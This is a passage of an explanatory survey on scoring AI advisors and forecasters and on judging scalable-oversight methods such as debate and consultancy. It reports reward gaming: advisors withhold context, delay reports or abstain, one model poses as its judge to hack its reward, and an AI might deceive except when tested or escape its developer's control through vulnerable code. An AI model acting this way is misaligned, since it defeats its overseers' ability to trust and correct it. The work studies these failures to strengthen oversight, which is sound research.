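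Qiu and colleagues' tests show some of this weakness. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, the scores favored deception as soon as two of the four were deceptive. The scores were more resistant to deception with the much smaller expert. The method still worked in a test with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models from three families, so it does more than reward similarity to a majority.

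Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, test the difference between honesty and knowledge more cleanly. They trained a small model with the Bayesian truth serum as its reward, treating 64 answers from the same model as the group of respondents. All 64 share that model's mistakes, but they can differ in whether they follow an opinion the user has stated. On 100 true-or-false questions, training cut the share of answers that changed when the user stated an opinion from 23% to 4%. Accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%. Without it, accuracy fell by 2 percentage points, well within chance, so the gain came from more honest answers rather than more knowledge.

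However, sycophancy on these questions hardly changed in three of the five models tested, though one of those was not very sycophantic to begin with. Rewarding only the predictions worked nearly as well as using the full score, which the theory doesn't explain. A variant of the truth serum with a stronger guarantee for small groups did not reduce sycophancy.

### Checking some of the answers

An evaluator who can find out even a few answers may not need peers' reports. Gao and colleagues proved that when the distribution of students' impressions is unknown, no method based only on students' reports can guarantee that careful, honest grading earns the highest reward. They then considered having a teaching assistant grade a random sample of the essays. In one scheme, students earn a reward for matching the assistant on the sample and a peer-prediction reward on the rest. A simpler scheme replaces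 the peer-prediction reward with a fixed one.

The simpler scheme makes honest effort each student's best choice whatever the others do. It also needs fewer of the assistant's grades than any suitable peer-prediction method Gao and colleagues knew of would need to make honesty the highest-reward equilibrium.

An evaluator could treat an advisor the same way by finding the outcomes of a random 10% of questions and multiplying the reward on those by ten. The average reward stays the same, so a proper scoring rule remains proper. Detecting the informed advisor's lead still takes about 250 outcomes, so it requires about 2,500 questions. The sample must be random, and the advisor must not be able to tell which questions the evaluator will check. If the evaluator checks only questions that resolve quickly, an advisor can earn full marks by working on those and repeating the consensus on long-range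 questions.

For questions that resolve late, the evaluator can save the forecasts and reference views and score them when the outcomes arrive. The evaluator can then check whether peer-prediction scores from the same period ranked the advisors correctly, even though it may be too late to reward the advisors themselves. If the rankings were wrong, the evaluator has a reason to stop using peer-prediction scores.

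With a lot of work, experts can answer some questions, such as whether a long proof or a safety analysis contains a serious error. The experts should reach their verdict without seeing the advice or the consensus, and the evaluator should allow for their mistakes. Suppose an expert panel is wrong on a random 10% of questions. An advisor that gives an event a 90.3% chance should expect the panel to say yes 82.3% of the time. After the evaluator adjusts both forecasts this way, the informed advisor's lead over the consensus shrinks from 0.017 to 0.011, and detecting it takes about 450 verdicts instead of 250.

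Experts who lean toward the consensus do more harm than experts who make random mistakes. If the panel adopts the consensus on 10% of questions and is right on the rest, an informed advisor whose own probability is 0.632 when the consensus is 0.8 gets its best expected score by reporting 0.668. Like Prendergast's worker, it does better by moving toward the opinion of whoever judges it. Debate and other ways of helping a judge could make expert verdicts cheaper, but they would not remove this incentive unless they also made the experts rely less on the consensus.

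## Rewarding an advisor for what it adds

When outcomes will eventually be known, an evaluator can reward an advisor with the difference between its score and the reference view's. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) builds a forecasting market on this idea. Under a *market scoring rule*, the market always has a current probability, which anyone may replace with their own. Once the outcome is known, each participant receives the score of their probability minus the score of the one they replaced. They cannot affect the earlier probability's score, so they do best by stating their true belief.

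An ordinary market needs people willing to bet against one another. If one person knows something and the others know they lack that information, nobody will trade, and the price never reflects it. Under Hanson's rule, a sponsor provides the money. Each participant in effect pays off the previous one, so the sponsor owes only the last report's score minus the opening report's score, however many people reported in between. A sponsor who opens the market at the consensus therefore pays only for improvements on it.

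### What the three advisors would earn

The table applies the rule to the running example when the consensus is 0.8, using the logarithmic score in bits.

| New report | Payment if the event happens | Payment if it does not | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Echo: 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent: 0.7 | −0.193 | +0.585 | −0.117 |
| Independent: 0.3 | −1.415 | +1.807 | −0.228 |
| Informed: 0.903 | +0.175 | −1.047 | +0.057 |
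| Informed: 0.632 | −0.341 | +0.881 | +0.109 |

The echo earns nothing, while the informed advisor earns 0.077 bits on average because the signals agree 62% of the time. This average equals the expected fall in entropy calculated earlier for the second signal. Hanson (2007) shows in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* that this equality holds for the logarithmic rule in general, provided the final probabilities are right. If the market opened at even odds, an advisor using the 70% signal alone would earn 0.119 bits. The signal adds less after the consensus because the consensus has already removed some of the uncertainty.

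The independent advisor has the same signal but loses 0.159 bits on average, because its report replaces a more accurate consensus. If it multiplied its odds by the consensus odds before reporting, it would gain 0.077 bits, as the informed advisor does. The rule therefore rewards an advisor for starting from the consensus and departing from it only as far as its own evidence justifies. Seeing the consensus doesn't give the advisor a reason to flatter anyone, as it did for the worker in Prendergast's model, because the advisor's reward depends on the outcome. The overseer should then adopt the advisor's probability as it stands, since combining it with the consensus would count the consensus twice.

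*Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a test environment for AI forecasters, uses the same formula to measure performance against the market price. Its forecasters do not see the price, so an advisor that has something to add, like the independent one, may still get a negative score.

### How advisors can game the reward

Rewarding disagreement itself to discourage echoes can favor an advisor that always contradicts the consensus over an informed one. Suppose an advisor wins a prize whenever it is right and the consensus is wrong, and loses nothing otherwise. In the running example, the advisor that always contradicts the consensus wins on 20% of questions, while the informed advisor never wins because its verdicts always match the consensus. Even a small bonus for disagreement distorts reports. If the evaluator adds a quarter of the squared distance from the consensus to the Brier score difference, an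 advisor does best by exaggerating every departure from the consensus by a third.

Empty disagreement shows up as large departures from the consensus with no gain in accuracy. An advisor that reports 0.2 whenever the consensus is 0.8, and 0.8 whenever it is 0.2, has a mean squared departure of 0.36 and an Alpha Score of −0.36. The market scoring rule addresses this by penalizing wrong departures as well as rewarding right ones.

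Contests that reward only the winner encourage advisors to gamble. Suppose a hundred advisors know only the consensus, and each adds or subtracts 0.2 at random on each of 25 questions. This worsens their Brier scores by 0.04 on average, but the luckiest of the hundred will typically finish roughly 0.04 ahead of the consensus. The informed advisor's expected lead is only 0.017, so it will usually lose. A lucky winner's lead tends to disappear in the next contest.

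The evaluator can avoid this problem by paying every advisor in proportion to its score difference. If there has to be a single prize, the evaluator can use each advisor's score to decide how many of a fixed number of lottery tickets it gets. Hanson mentions lottery tickets as a way to get honest reports from people who dislike risk.

An advisor can also improve its average score by answering only easy questions. An echo that answers only when a well-calibrated price is 97% has a Brier score of 0.029, far better than the informed advisor's 0.143. Rewarding advisors for their improvement over the price's score removes that advantage, but the average can still mislead. If the informed advisor answered only when its two signals disagreed, its average improvement per answered question would rise from 0.017 to 0.028, while its average over all questions would fall to 0.011. The evaluator should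 therefore publish how many questions each advisor answered and count a skipped question as zero improvement.

A training reward can produce a similar evasion. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), a model had to give an answer and state its confidence. When the reward was the Brier score alone, the model answered "Unknown" with near-zero stated confidence in about 40% of samples. Adding a reward for correct answers gave the best results on both accuracy and the Brier score.

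Whether a participant gains by holding information back depends on how that information combines with what others know. Suppose the market opens at even odds, one participant has the 70% signal and another has the 80% signal. The participant with the 70% signal does best by reporting honestly at once, which earns 0.119 bits on average. Waiting until the other has reported earns 0.077 bits, and reporting the opposite of the signal, then correcting it after the other has built on the mistake, loses 0.051. But in the earlier example of two coins, the first person to reveal a coin earns nothing and the second earns a full bit, so both would wait.

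Advisors who delay strategically submit their reports just before the deadline, even though their search logs contain the evidence much earlier. To prevent this, the evaluator can collect sealed reports at one fixed time, combine them and split the improvement among the advisors according to their Shapley values. Each coin holder then earns half a bit and has no reason to wait.

### Changing a belief and improving it

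If the outcome is not yet known, an evaluator might reward an advisor for how much its advice changed the overseer's mind. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, give an example in which this encourages the advisor to withhold context. An event has a 10% chance. The advisor knows a true but incomplete claim that would raise the overseer's probability to 40%, and further context that would then lower it to 20%.

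The overseer can estimate the value of the advice by assuming their new belief is correct and calculating how much better it should score than their old one. The next table compares that estimate with the average payment under a market scoring rule, which pays according to the outcome.

| What the advisor reveals | Overseer's new belief | Value by the overseer's own estimate | Average payment once the outcome is known |
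|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 0.4 | 0.449 bits | −0.068 bits |
| The claim and the context | 0.2 | 0.064 bits | +0.064 bits |

The overseer estimates that the half-truth is worth seven times as much as the full account, although the half-truth leaves the overseer worse informed than before. The estimate uses the same formula as CruxBench, so it too can never be negative. The two measures agree only if the overseer's new belief is the right one given everything the advisor knows.

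An evaluator can detect this kind of persuasion by comparing how far beliefs moved with how much their scores improved on questions that have since resolved. Large movements with no improvement suggest that the advisor is selecting what to reveal. If possible, the evaluator should delay the reward until the outcome is known.

### Training forecasters on resolved questions

Developers now train language models to forecast by rewarding them according to how events turned out. Many use a method called GRPO, in which the model answers the same question several times and training reinforces the answers that scored above the group's average. *Future-as-Label* (2026), for example, generated four forecasts per question, gave each a logarithmic score and subtracted the mean of the four scores.

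This method compares each answer with the model's own average performance. Adding a market baseline would change nothing, because the market's score is the same for all four answers and cancels when the developer subtracts their mean. Whether the model sees the market price matters more, as does whether the reward comes from the outcome or from the price itself.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, rewarded a 14-billion-parameter model according to its Brier score, where lower is better. In the largest training run, they also deducted points for gibberish, non-English text and missing explanations, and could add points for a good explanation. They gave the model recent headlines and used the market price only for comparison. On 1,265 test questions, the average of seven forecasts from the trained model scored 0.190, compared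 with 0.215 for the untrained model, 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1 and 0.151 for the market price.

The trained model's forecasts may still have contained information that the price lacked. In a simulation, the model bet one share on every question, yes if its forecast was above the price and no if it was below, and made $52 after a small charge for costs. If the bets were independent and the prices fair, chance would typically move the total by about $14. If the questions were related, chance could move it further, and the $52 would be weaker evidence.

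Standard GRPO also divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, which can reward an overconfident forecast more than an honest one. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and the model gives two answers, 0.8 and 1. Under the Brier score, 1 is better by 0.04 if the event happens and worse by 0.36 if it doesn't, so 0.8 is better on average. The division makes both gaps the same size, so 1 scores higher on average because it is the better answer 80% of the time. In Turtel and colleagues' tests without other safeguards, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90% with standard GRPO, compared with 7.9% without the division.

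*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2026) instead rewarded small models for getting close to market prices on Polymarket. After training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters was closer to those prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But a model that simply repeated the market price would have scored best, so this result measures agreement with the market.

Levy used prices because single outcomes are noisy. When Levy trained models on resolved questions, they learned to answer 50% every time. In an addendum from October 2026, Levy says that dividing by the standard deviation weakens these outcome-based results, and Turtel and colleagues' success suggests that outcomes can work with a better method and more questions. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes using prices as trading variance for bias, since prices give steadier feedback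 but include the market's mistakes. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends using both, because it is hard for a model trained only on market prices to surpass the market.

*Trading-R1* (2025) includes a market baseline in its reward, but for a different task, recommending whether to buy or sell shares. The reward is based on a share's return minus the overall market's return, so the model gets no credit for recommending a share that rises only as much as the market. This baseline is a return, not anyone's forecast.

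In March 2026 the forecasting company Mantic reported, in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, that it had trained a larger open model, gpt-oss-120b, on about 10,000 questions with a Brier reward and no crowd baseline. The model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8 on a Metaculus scale where 0 means always answering 50% and 100 is perfect, which put it slightly above the leading general models of the time. It received 40% of the weight in the best mixture of models, and removing it hurt the mixture more than removing any other model except Grok 4. So it added something to the other models' forecasts, although Mantic seems to have chosen the mixture on the test questions, which would make the contribution look larger.

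In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let a model search the web during training but hid the market price from it. The model earned less for failing to submit a forecast than for answering 50%, and the share of questions it answered rose from 79% to almost 100%. Its calibration error fell by 31%. On 265 test questions, the trained model scored 0.254 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256, where lower is better. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, better than either model, although Afifi and colleagues present the result as beating the frontier models.

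When the models could see the price, they scored between 0.186 and 0.215, and none reliably beat the price's 0.189. Afifi and colleagues hid the price to avoid measuring how well the models copied it. However, a reward that leaves out the price trains a model to be an independent advisor, and the researchers did not report whether combining its forecasts with the price improved on the price alone.

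The reference can also be the forecaster's own earlier answer. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, trained a model to revise another model's forecasts on related questions. Training penalized inaccuracy, logical contradictions and distance from the original forecasts, in roughly equal measure. The Brier score improved by 9.3%, compared with 6.6% from averaging ten runs of the original forecaster. The distance penalty discourages justified changes as well as unfounded ones. If training penalized only inaccuracy and distance, and weighted them equally, the model would move only halfway to the right answer and get 75% of the available improvement.

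### Rewarding good reasoning instead of outcomes

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, November 2026) used no outcomes in the reward. A second model graded each stage of the forecaster's research on its searches, use of evidence, inferences, probabilities and record-keeping. Fabricated facts and other serious errors scored −1. The forecaster also learned to summarize its findings periodically and discard the raw material.

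On 126 Polymarket questions, the model's Alpha Score against the market rose from −0.087 to −0.012, which still left it slightly behind the market price. The reward had no market baseline. Most of the improvement came before the rubric rewards were introduced.

| Version of the model | Alpha Score against the market |
|---|---|
| Untrained | −0.087 |
| With periodic summaries | −0.059 |
| After training on example research | −0.028 |
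| After training with rubric rewards | −0.012 |

The last step's gain of 0.016 is too small to establish with 126 questions. The evidence is stronger on 229 ForecastBench questions, where the last step improved the Brier score from 0.192 to 0.151. But the same rubric and training algorithm made the model worse on the Polymarket questions when it worked without periodic summaries.

A rubric gives feedback without waiting for events, but an advisor can earn full marks by arguing well for the consensus. Chai and colleagues also found that research with reasoning errors led to the right verdict about as often as research without them. They conclude that outcomes are a poor guide to reasoning. The finding could equally mean that the errors they looked for do little harm to forecasts.

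### Buying information about information

In April 2026, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh proposed judging advice without outcomes by letting the overseer buy more information about it. They start from the old problem that buyers can't tell what information is worth until they have seen it, and then they no longer need to pay for it. An earlier design, the Information Bazaar, lets an AI agent inspect the information and decide whether to buy it for the overseer. The agent may still be misled, as in the example of the missing context.

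In a *recursive information market*, that agent can go back to the market before deciding.

1. The overseer posts a decision, and sellers offer information about it.
2. An AI agent inspects the offers and asks the market for information about them, such as a fact-check.
3. Another agent inspects those new offers in the same way, and so on down to a fixed depth.
4. Each agent decides what to buy using everything bought at the deeper levels. All the purchased information then goes to the overseer.

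The last step matters because a fact bought to check an offer may also be relevant to the original decision. Suppose someone is choosing between rice and legumes, and learns that rice is unhealthy and that raw legumes are toxic. They may learn that boiling removes the toxins only when checking the claim about legumes. If the final decision ignores that fact, they will choose rice and miss the best option, boiled legumes.

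Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that an ideal Bayesian buyer, before seeing any offers, would expect to do at least as well with this procedure as with any other that uses only purchased information.

For training AI, they propose a related reward. Copies of a model speak in turn, and the evaluator records what the overseer would decide after each statement. At the end, the overseer uses everything said to estimate how much each statement improved the decision. This works like a market scoring rule with the overseer's final belief in place of the outcome. In the earlier example, a copy that makes the misleading claim has an expected loss of 0.068 bits if another copy supplies the context, and that second copy earns 0.132 bits, so the threat of correction should deter such claims.

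The method can also discourage a copy from revealing the truth. Suppose one copy could reveal a true fact that points to the better choice, but another could cast doubt on it at little cost. A third fact would settle the matter, but it costs 100 to produce, and the better choice is worth only 1 more than the alternative. No copy will produce the third fact, so the first copy has no reason to reveal its own. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge this failure. They hope to prove that the loss can never exceed the cost of defending the right answer, but have not done so.

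They have built a working server for the market but report no experiments. They have not tested whether real language models judge purchases well enough for the theory to apply, whether sellers would collude, or how often a deeper round of checking improves a decision by more than it costs. The training reward also depends on at least one copy knowing the correction. As with peer prediction, a mistake that all the copies share can earn credit.

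## Judging methods for overseeing AI systems that know more than their overseers

As an AI system comes to know more than its overseer, its answers become harder for the overseer to judge. *Scalable oversight* covers methods that people or weaker models use to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. In a typical experiment, the overseer, called the *judge*, gets a question with two possible answers and hears arguments from a stronger AI.

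In *consultancy*, one AI argues for an answer, and the judge can usually question it. The experimenter normally assigns the side, so the AI argues for the wrong answer half the time. In *open consultancy*, the AI chooses its own side. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AIs argue for opposite answers, in the hope that lies are easier to expose than to defend. Consultancy is the closest to everyday use because, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the judge's position.

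### Two baselines

An oversight method should do better than both a judge working alone and a judge who accepts whatever the AI says. The second baseline, deference, is often much harder to beat.

The table shows 100 invented yes-or-no questions. The judge alone gets 60 right and the AI gets 85 right, with unrelated errors.

| Before the arguments | Questions | Right: judge alone | Right: judge using the method | Right: plain deference |
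|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge right, AI right | 51 | 51 | 49 | 51 |
| Judge right, AI wrong | 9 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| Judge wrong, AI right | 34 | 0 | 25 | 34 |
| Judge wrong, AI wrong | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 80 | 85 |

The method corrects 26 of the judge's 40 errors and causes 6 new ones, so accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. The judge would have reached 85% by accepting every answer from the AI without reading the arguments. An evaluator who compared the result only with the judge's prior would miss this and call the method a success. With the method, the judge catches 6 of the AI's 15 errors but rejects 11 of its 85 right answers, so some of the AI's information is lost.

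The judge beats deference here only if the share of wrong answers the judge catches is more than 5.7 times (85 ÷ 15) the share of right answers the judge rejects. This judge catches 40% of wrong answers and rejects 13% of right ones, a ratio of only 3.1. If the AI were right 99% of the time, the ratio would have to exceed 99. Deference therefore gets harder to beat as AI systems improve, even if judges get no worse at spotting errors.

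### Weak models judging strong ones

Researchers often use weaker language models as judges because they are cheaper than people. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used 128 questions from each of nine tasks, including reading comprehension, mathematics, logic and questions with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro supplied the arguments, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

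Debate led to more accurate judgments than consultancy with assigned sides. This is a weak test, as the researchers acknowledged, because half the time a consultancy judge hears only the wrong side. Results were mixed when debate was compared with the judge answering alone. On reading tasks where only the debaters could see the article, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, but judges did better still when they read the article themselves. On text questions with no hidden information, GPT-3.5 did better with debate than alone (p = 0.037), Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and the other two judges did worse with debate.

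When the AI could choose its side, it picked the right answer on 88% of the reading questions, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the image questions. These percentages are the deference baselines. Judges in open consultancy tended to go along with the AI even when it was wrong. Judges in open debate caught many more of its wrong answers but accepted somewhat fewer of its right ones. That drop matters because most of the AI's answers are right. If 84% are right, rejecting an extra 1% of them lowers accuracy as much as catching an extra 5.25% of the wrong ones raises it.

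Later work has examined when debate helps. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one AI propose a solution to a programming or logic problem and a second, the critic, agree or disagree with it. Neither had to defend a view it did not hold. The researchers compared this setup with open consultancy, using five pairs of stronger and weaker models.

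Debate helped in three of the five pairs, where judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions while rejecting about as many right ones as before. In the other two, the critic was no better at recognizing a wrong solution than the judge was from reading the solution alone. Those judges also checked less themselves once a critic had spoken. When the model gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had checked the solution itself 67% to 82% of the time under consultancy but only 16% to 31% under debate. Adding rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference in any pair.

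Elasky and colleagues avoided accuracy because it favours judges who give the same verdict every time. They used *macro-F1*, which scores the judge separately on right and wrong solutions and averages the two. Each score is 2h ÷ (2h + e), where h is the number of solutions of that kind the judge identified correctly, and e is the number it missed plus the number it wrongly identified as that kind. In the invented example, the method scores 0.63. Deference scores 0.46 because it never rejects anything and so scores zero on the wrong solutions. Deference still gives more correct verdicts, so the choice of measure depends on what the overseer wants from the judge.

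Comparisons can also control for the benefit of hearing more advice. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) includes comparisons with the judge alone and with *double consultancy*, in which the judge reads two independent sets of arguments. The comparison with double consultancy shows whether the exchange between the AIs adds anything to two separate opinions. In Elasky and colleagues' tests on programming problems, debate still outperformed consultancy when a second consultant was added.

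### How much an AI gains by telling the truth

If the overseer only wants right answers now, an oversight method should do better than simply deferring to the AI. But Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that the judge's accuracy can be misleading when its verdict also serves as the AI's reward. They imagine a method called OpenTrust, in which the AI chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose a side on school mathematics problems, it chose the right answer more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would make the judge very accurate, but the AI would get the same reward for lying.

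They propose the *agent score difference*, or ASD, which measures how much more an AI earns by arguing for the true answer than for the false one:

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge assigns to the true answer after the AI has argued for it. p(false) is the probability that the judge assigns to the false answer after the AI has argued for that one in a separate run. The two probabilities need not add up to 1. If the judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the ASD is 0.29 in natural logarithms. Under OpenTrust, both probabilities are 1, so the ASD is zero.

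In the running example, three overseers can be equally accurate and still give an AI very different incentives.

| Overseer | Right verdicts | Average ASD |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the consensus, whatever the AI argues | 80% | 0.83 |
| Learns the second signal from the arguments and combines it correctly with the consensus, whichever side the AI takes | 80% | 1.17 |
| Believes whatever the informed advisor argues | 80% | 0 |

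The first overseer learns nothing from the AI but still rewards true answers, because the consensus is usually right. The second adds the 70% signal, which makes the true answer more believable on average. The third is right 80% of the time only because the informed advisor happens to argue for what it believes.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested the measure on 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Three stronger models supplied the arguments, and two of them did so both with and without a calculator. The researchers replaced the logarithms with Brier scores, which makes the ASD twice the gap between the two probabilities, so it can be at most 2.

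| Method | ASD |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, with no questions from the judge | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

When the judge heard a single argument from the AI, the AI had no more reason to be truthful than if the judge had ignored it. Consultancy was far worse, with the judge's probability for the AI's answer only about 14 to 18 percentage points higher when that answer was true. The researchers suspect that questioning the AI gave it more chances to mislead the judge. Debate's advantage over the judge alone was much smaller, and it was measured with one weak judge on a fairly easy type of problem. More persuasive debaters were also associated with a higher ASD, which is encouraging if the pattern continues in stronger models.

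### Checking an AI's answers by research

People can often look things up before deciding whether to believe an AI. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of whether people do this well enough to be right more often than if they always accepted the AI's answer. Both used two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The researchers told participants that the AI was correct most of the time but not always. It was right on exactly 75% of the questions.

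In the first study, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. For each question, they gave a probability, talked freely with GPT-3.5 and then revised their answer, which took about seven minutes. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, significantly below the 75% they would have achieved by accepting the model's answers. They answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's original answer was wrong, but given their overall accuracy, they must also have rejected about 100 of its 576 right answers.

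Reading both arguments had no significant effect on overall accuracy (73%, against 69% without them). It made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but it also made them trust the model less in general, with no clear sign that their trust fell more when the model was wrong. Their probabilities scored worse than those of people who had not read the arguments. Telling participants about a possible bonus for good questioning made no significant difference.

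The second study gave people much more time. Each of 106 freelancers spent about 16 hours on 48 questions. For each question, they stated a probability, read GPT-4's answer and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. This guidance did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it (p = 0.19). Neither group beat the 75% from deferring to GPT-4. In the first of two waves of participants, the guided group did slightly worse. In the second wave, when participants earned $15 for every right answer, the groups did not differ. Subject experts later reviewed the guidance for the questions GPT-4 had got wrong and judged only 39% of its suggestions likely to help a non-expert.

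Research made people in both groups more confident in the AI's answers, even the wrong ones. Some participants said they had found nothing that contradicted the AI and took this as evidence that it was right. The researchers call this *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports an existing belief.

Confidence in a wrong answer can reasonably rise sometimes, but it should not rise on average. In the running example, suppose the consensus gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of an event that will not happen. The 70% signal will point to "no" 70% of the time, so an overseer who reads it correctly will have odds of about 2.8 to 1 on average (a geometric mean). If confidence in wrong answers rises on average over a representative set of questions, people are misreading the evidence or finding an unrepresentative part of it.

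Ten other people answered the same questions using web searches but no AI. They averaged 73%, about the same as the main groups. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main study, while another two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answer lowered scores, but their average suggests that it helped little.

These null results contrast with a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking with a model did better than either people or the model alone. The conference version of the later work, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), reanalyzes the 2022 transcripts. On a test of factual knowledge, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. They were most accurate when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest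 that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers on the rest. If so, much of the gain came from people knowing things the model didn't, and it would shrink as models learn more. Message counts are indirect evidence, but harder questions could also lead to longer conversations. The pattern did not appear in a reading task based on long stories.

### Counting corrections and new errors

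The judge's overall accuracy depends on what the judge already knew, the errors the AI corrects and the errors it causes. To separate these effects, the evaluator can record the judge's prior before presenting the arguments, as in the recording procedure, and fill in a table like the 100-question one.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recorded enough data to do this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They had 68 people with mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 judge factual claims about the disease, using arguments from GPT-4o. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. The published percentages imply the following counts.

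| Method | Sessions | Wrong answers corrected | New errors | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 448 | 79 | 85 | −6 |
| Debate | 448 | 74 | 43 | +31 |

Under consultancy, 164 answers changed, although the net change was small. Debate corrected slightly fewer errors than consultancy, so its whole advantage came from introducing about half as many new ones.

In the consultancy sessions, accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the AI argued for the right answer and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for the wrong one. The comparison with debate therefore depends on how often the consultant is wrong, which was about half the time here because the experimenters assigned its side. If people responded in the same way to an AI that was right 85% of the time, consultancy would give 77% accuracy, more than debate's 70%. Always deferring to the AI would give 85%. This calculation probably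 overstates consultancy's accuracy, because an AI's natural mistakes tend to be on harder questions, where judges are less likely to notice them.

An average can also hide opposite effects on judges who start with different beliefs. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) told copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a correct or a false general belief about a scientific topic, then had them judge arguments by Claude Opus 4.5.

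| Method | Judges given the correct belief | Judges given the false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| Consultancy | 92% → 75% | 11% → 21% |

Debate strengthened the judge's existing belief and consultancy weakened it, but neither method changed overall accuracy significantly. Other judges behaved differently. For example, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% when it was given the false belief.

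In the same study, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028) among people who read a debate and stayed close to 50% among those who read a consultancy. But the debate group started below 50%, so guessing again at random would have raised its accuracy to about 50%. The two groups ended about 9 points apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance with fewer than a hundred people in each.

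Random changes of mind cause a similar problem when an evaluator splits results by the judge's first answer. They would produce corrections among judges who began wrong and new errors among those who began right, even if the advice had no effect. To measure them, the evaluator can ask a control group to answer twice without help.

### When nobody knows the right answer

All these counts require knowing the right answers, but overseers most need help on questions whose answers they don't know. Rewarding the AI for changing the judge's mind would not solve this problem, since in Rahman and colleagues' consultancy sessions it would have rewarded 85 new errors as well as 79 corrections. Peer prediction doesn't require knowing the right answers, but it can reward mistakes that models share.

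Evaluators usually test oversight methods on questions whose answers they know but hide from the judge and the AI. The questions should be too hard for the judge but not for the experts who supply the answers. If a method works well on these, there is some reason to trust it on similar questions that nobody has answered.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems. They used a weaker model's verdicts as the reward and kept the correct answers hidden, using them only to measure the results. When the model simply presented its solution, accuracy peaked early and then fell while the reward kept rising, so anyone watching only the reward would have thought that training was going well. The model had learned to write comments as if it were the judge, and by 60% of the way through training, it did so in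 almost every solution.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticize its own solutions in a separate role. The judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy largely held up instead of falling. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the reward was based on the correct answers. The researchers had to limit the length of the critic's replies because in early trials it won almost every time by writing long ones.

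Such results may not carry over to questions without checkable answers. Mathematics gives a judge something definite to verify, but a persuasive, wrong argument about policy or values may be much harder to catch. The judge and the trained model in this experiment were also similar systems, whereas people may differ more from the AI they oversee. In most tests, models argue for a false answer because the experimenter told them to. An AI with its own reasons to deceive might do so better, and it might answer honestly whenever it recognized a test.

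Averages over test questions can also miss rare failures. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues give the example of a single piece of vulnerable code that gets past the judge and lets an AI copy itself out of its developer's control. They suggest measuring the worst ASD as well as the average. But an evaluator needs about 3,000 questions with known answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a failure that occurs once in 1,000 questions.
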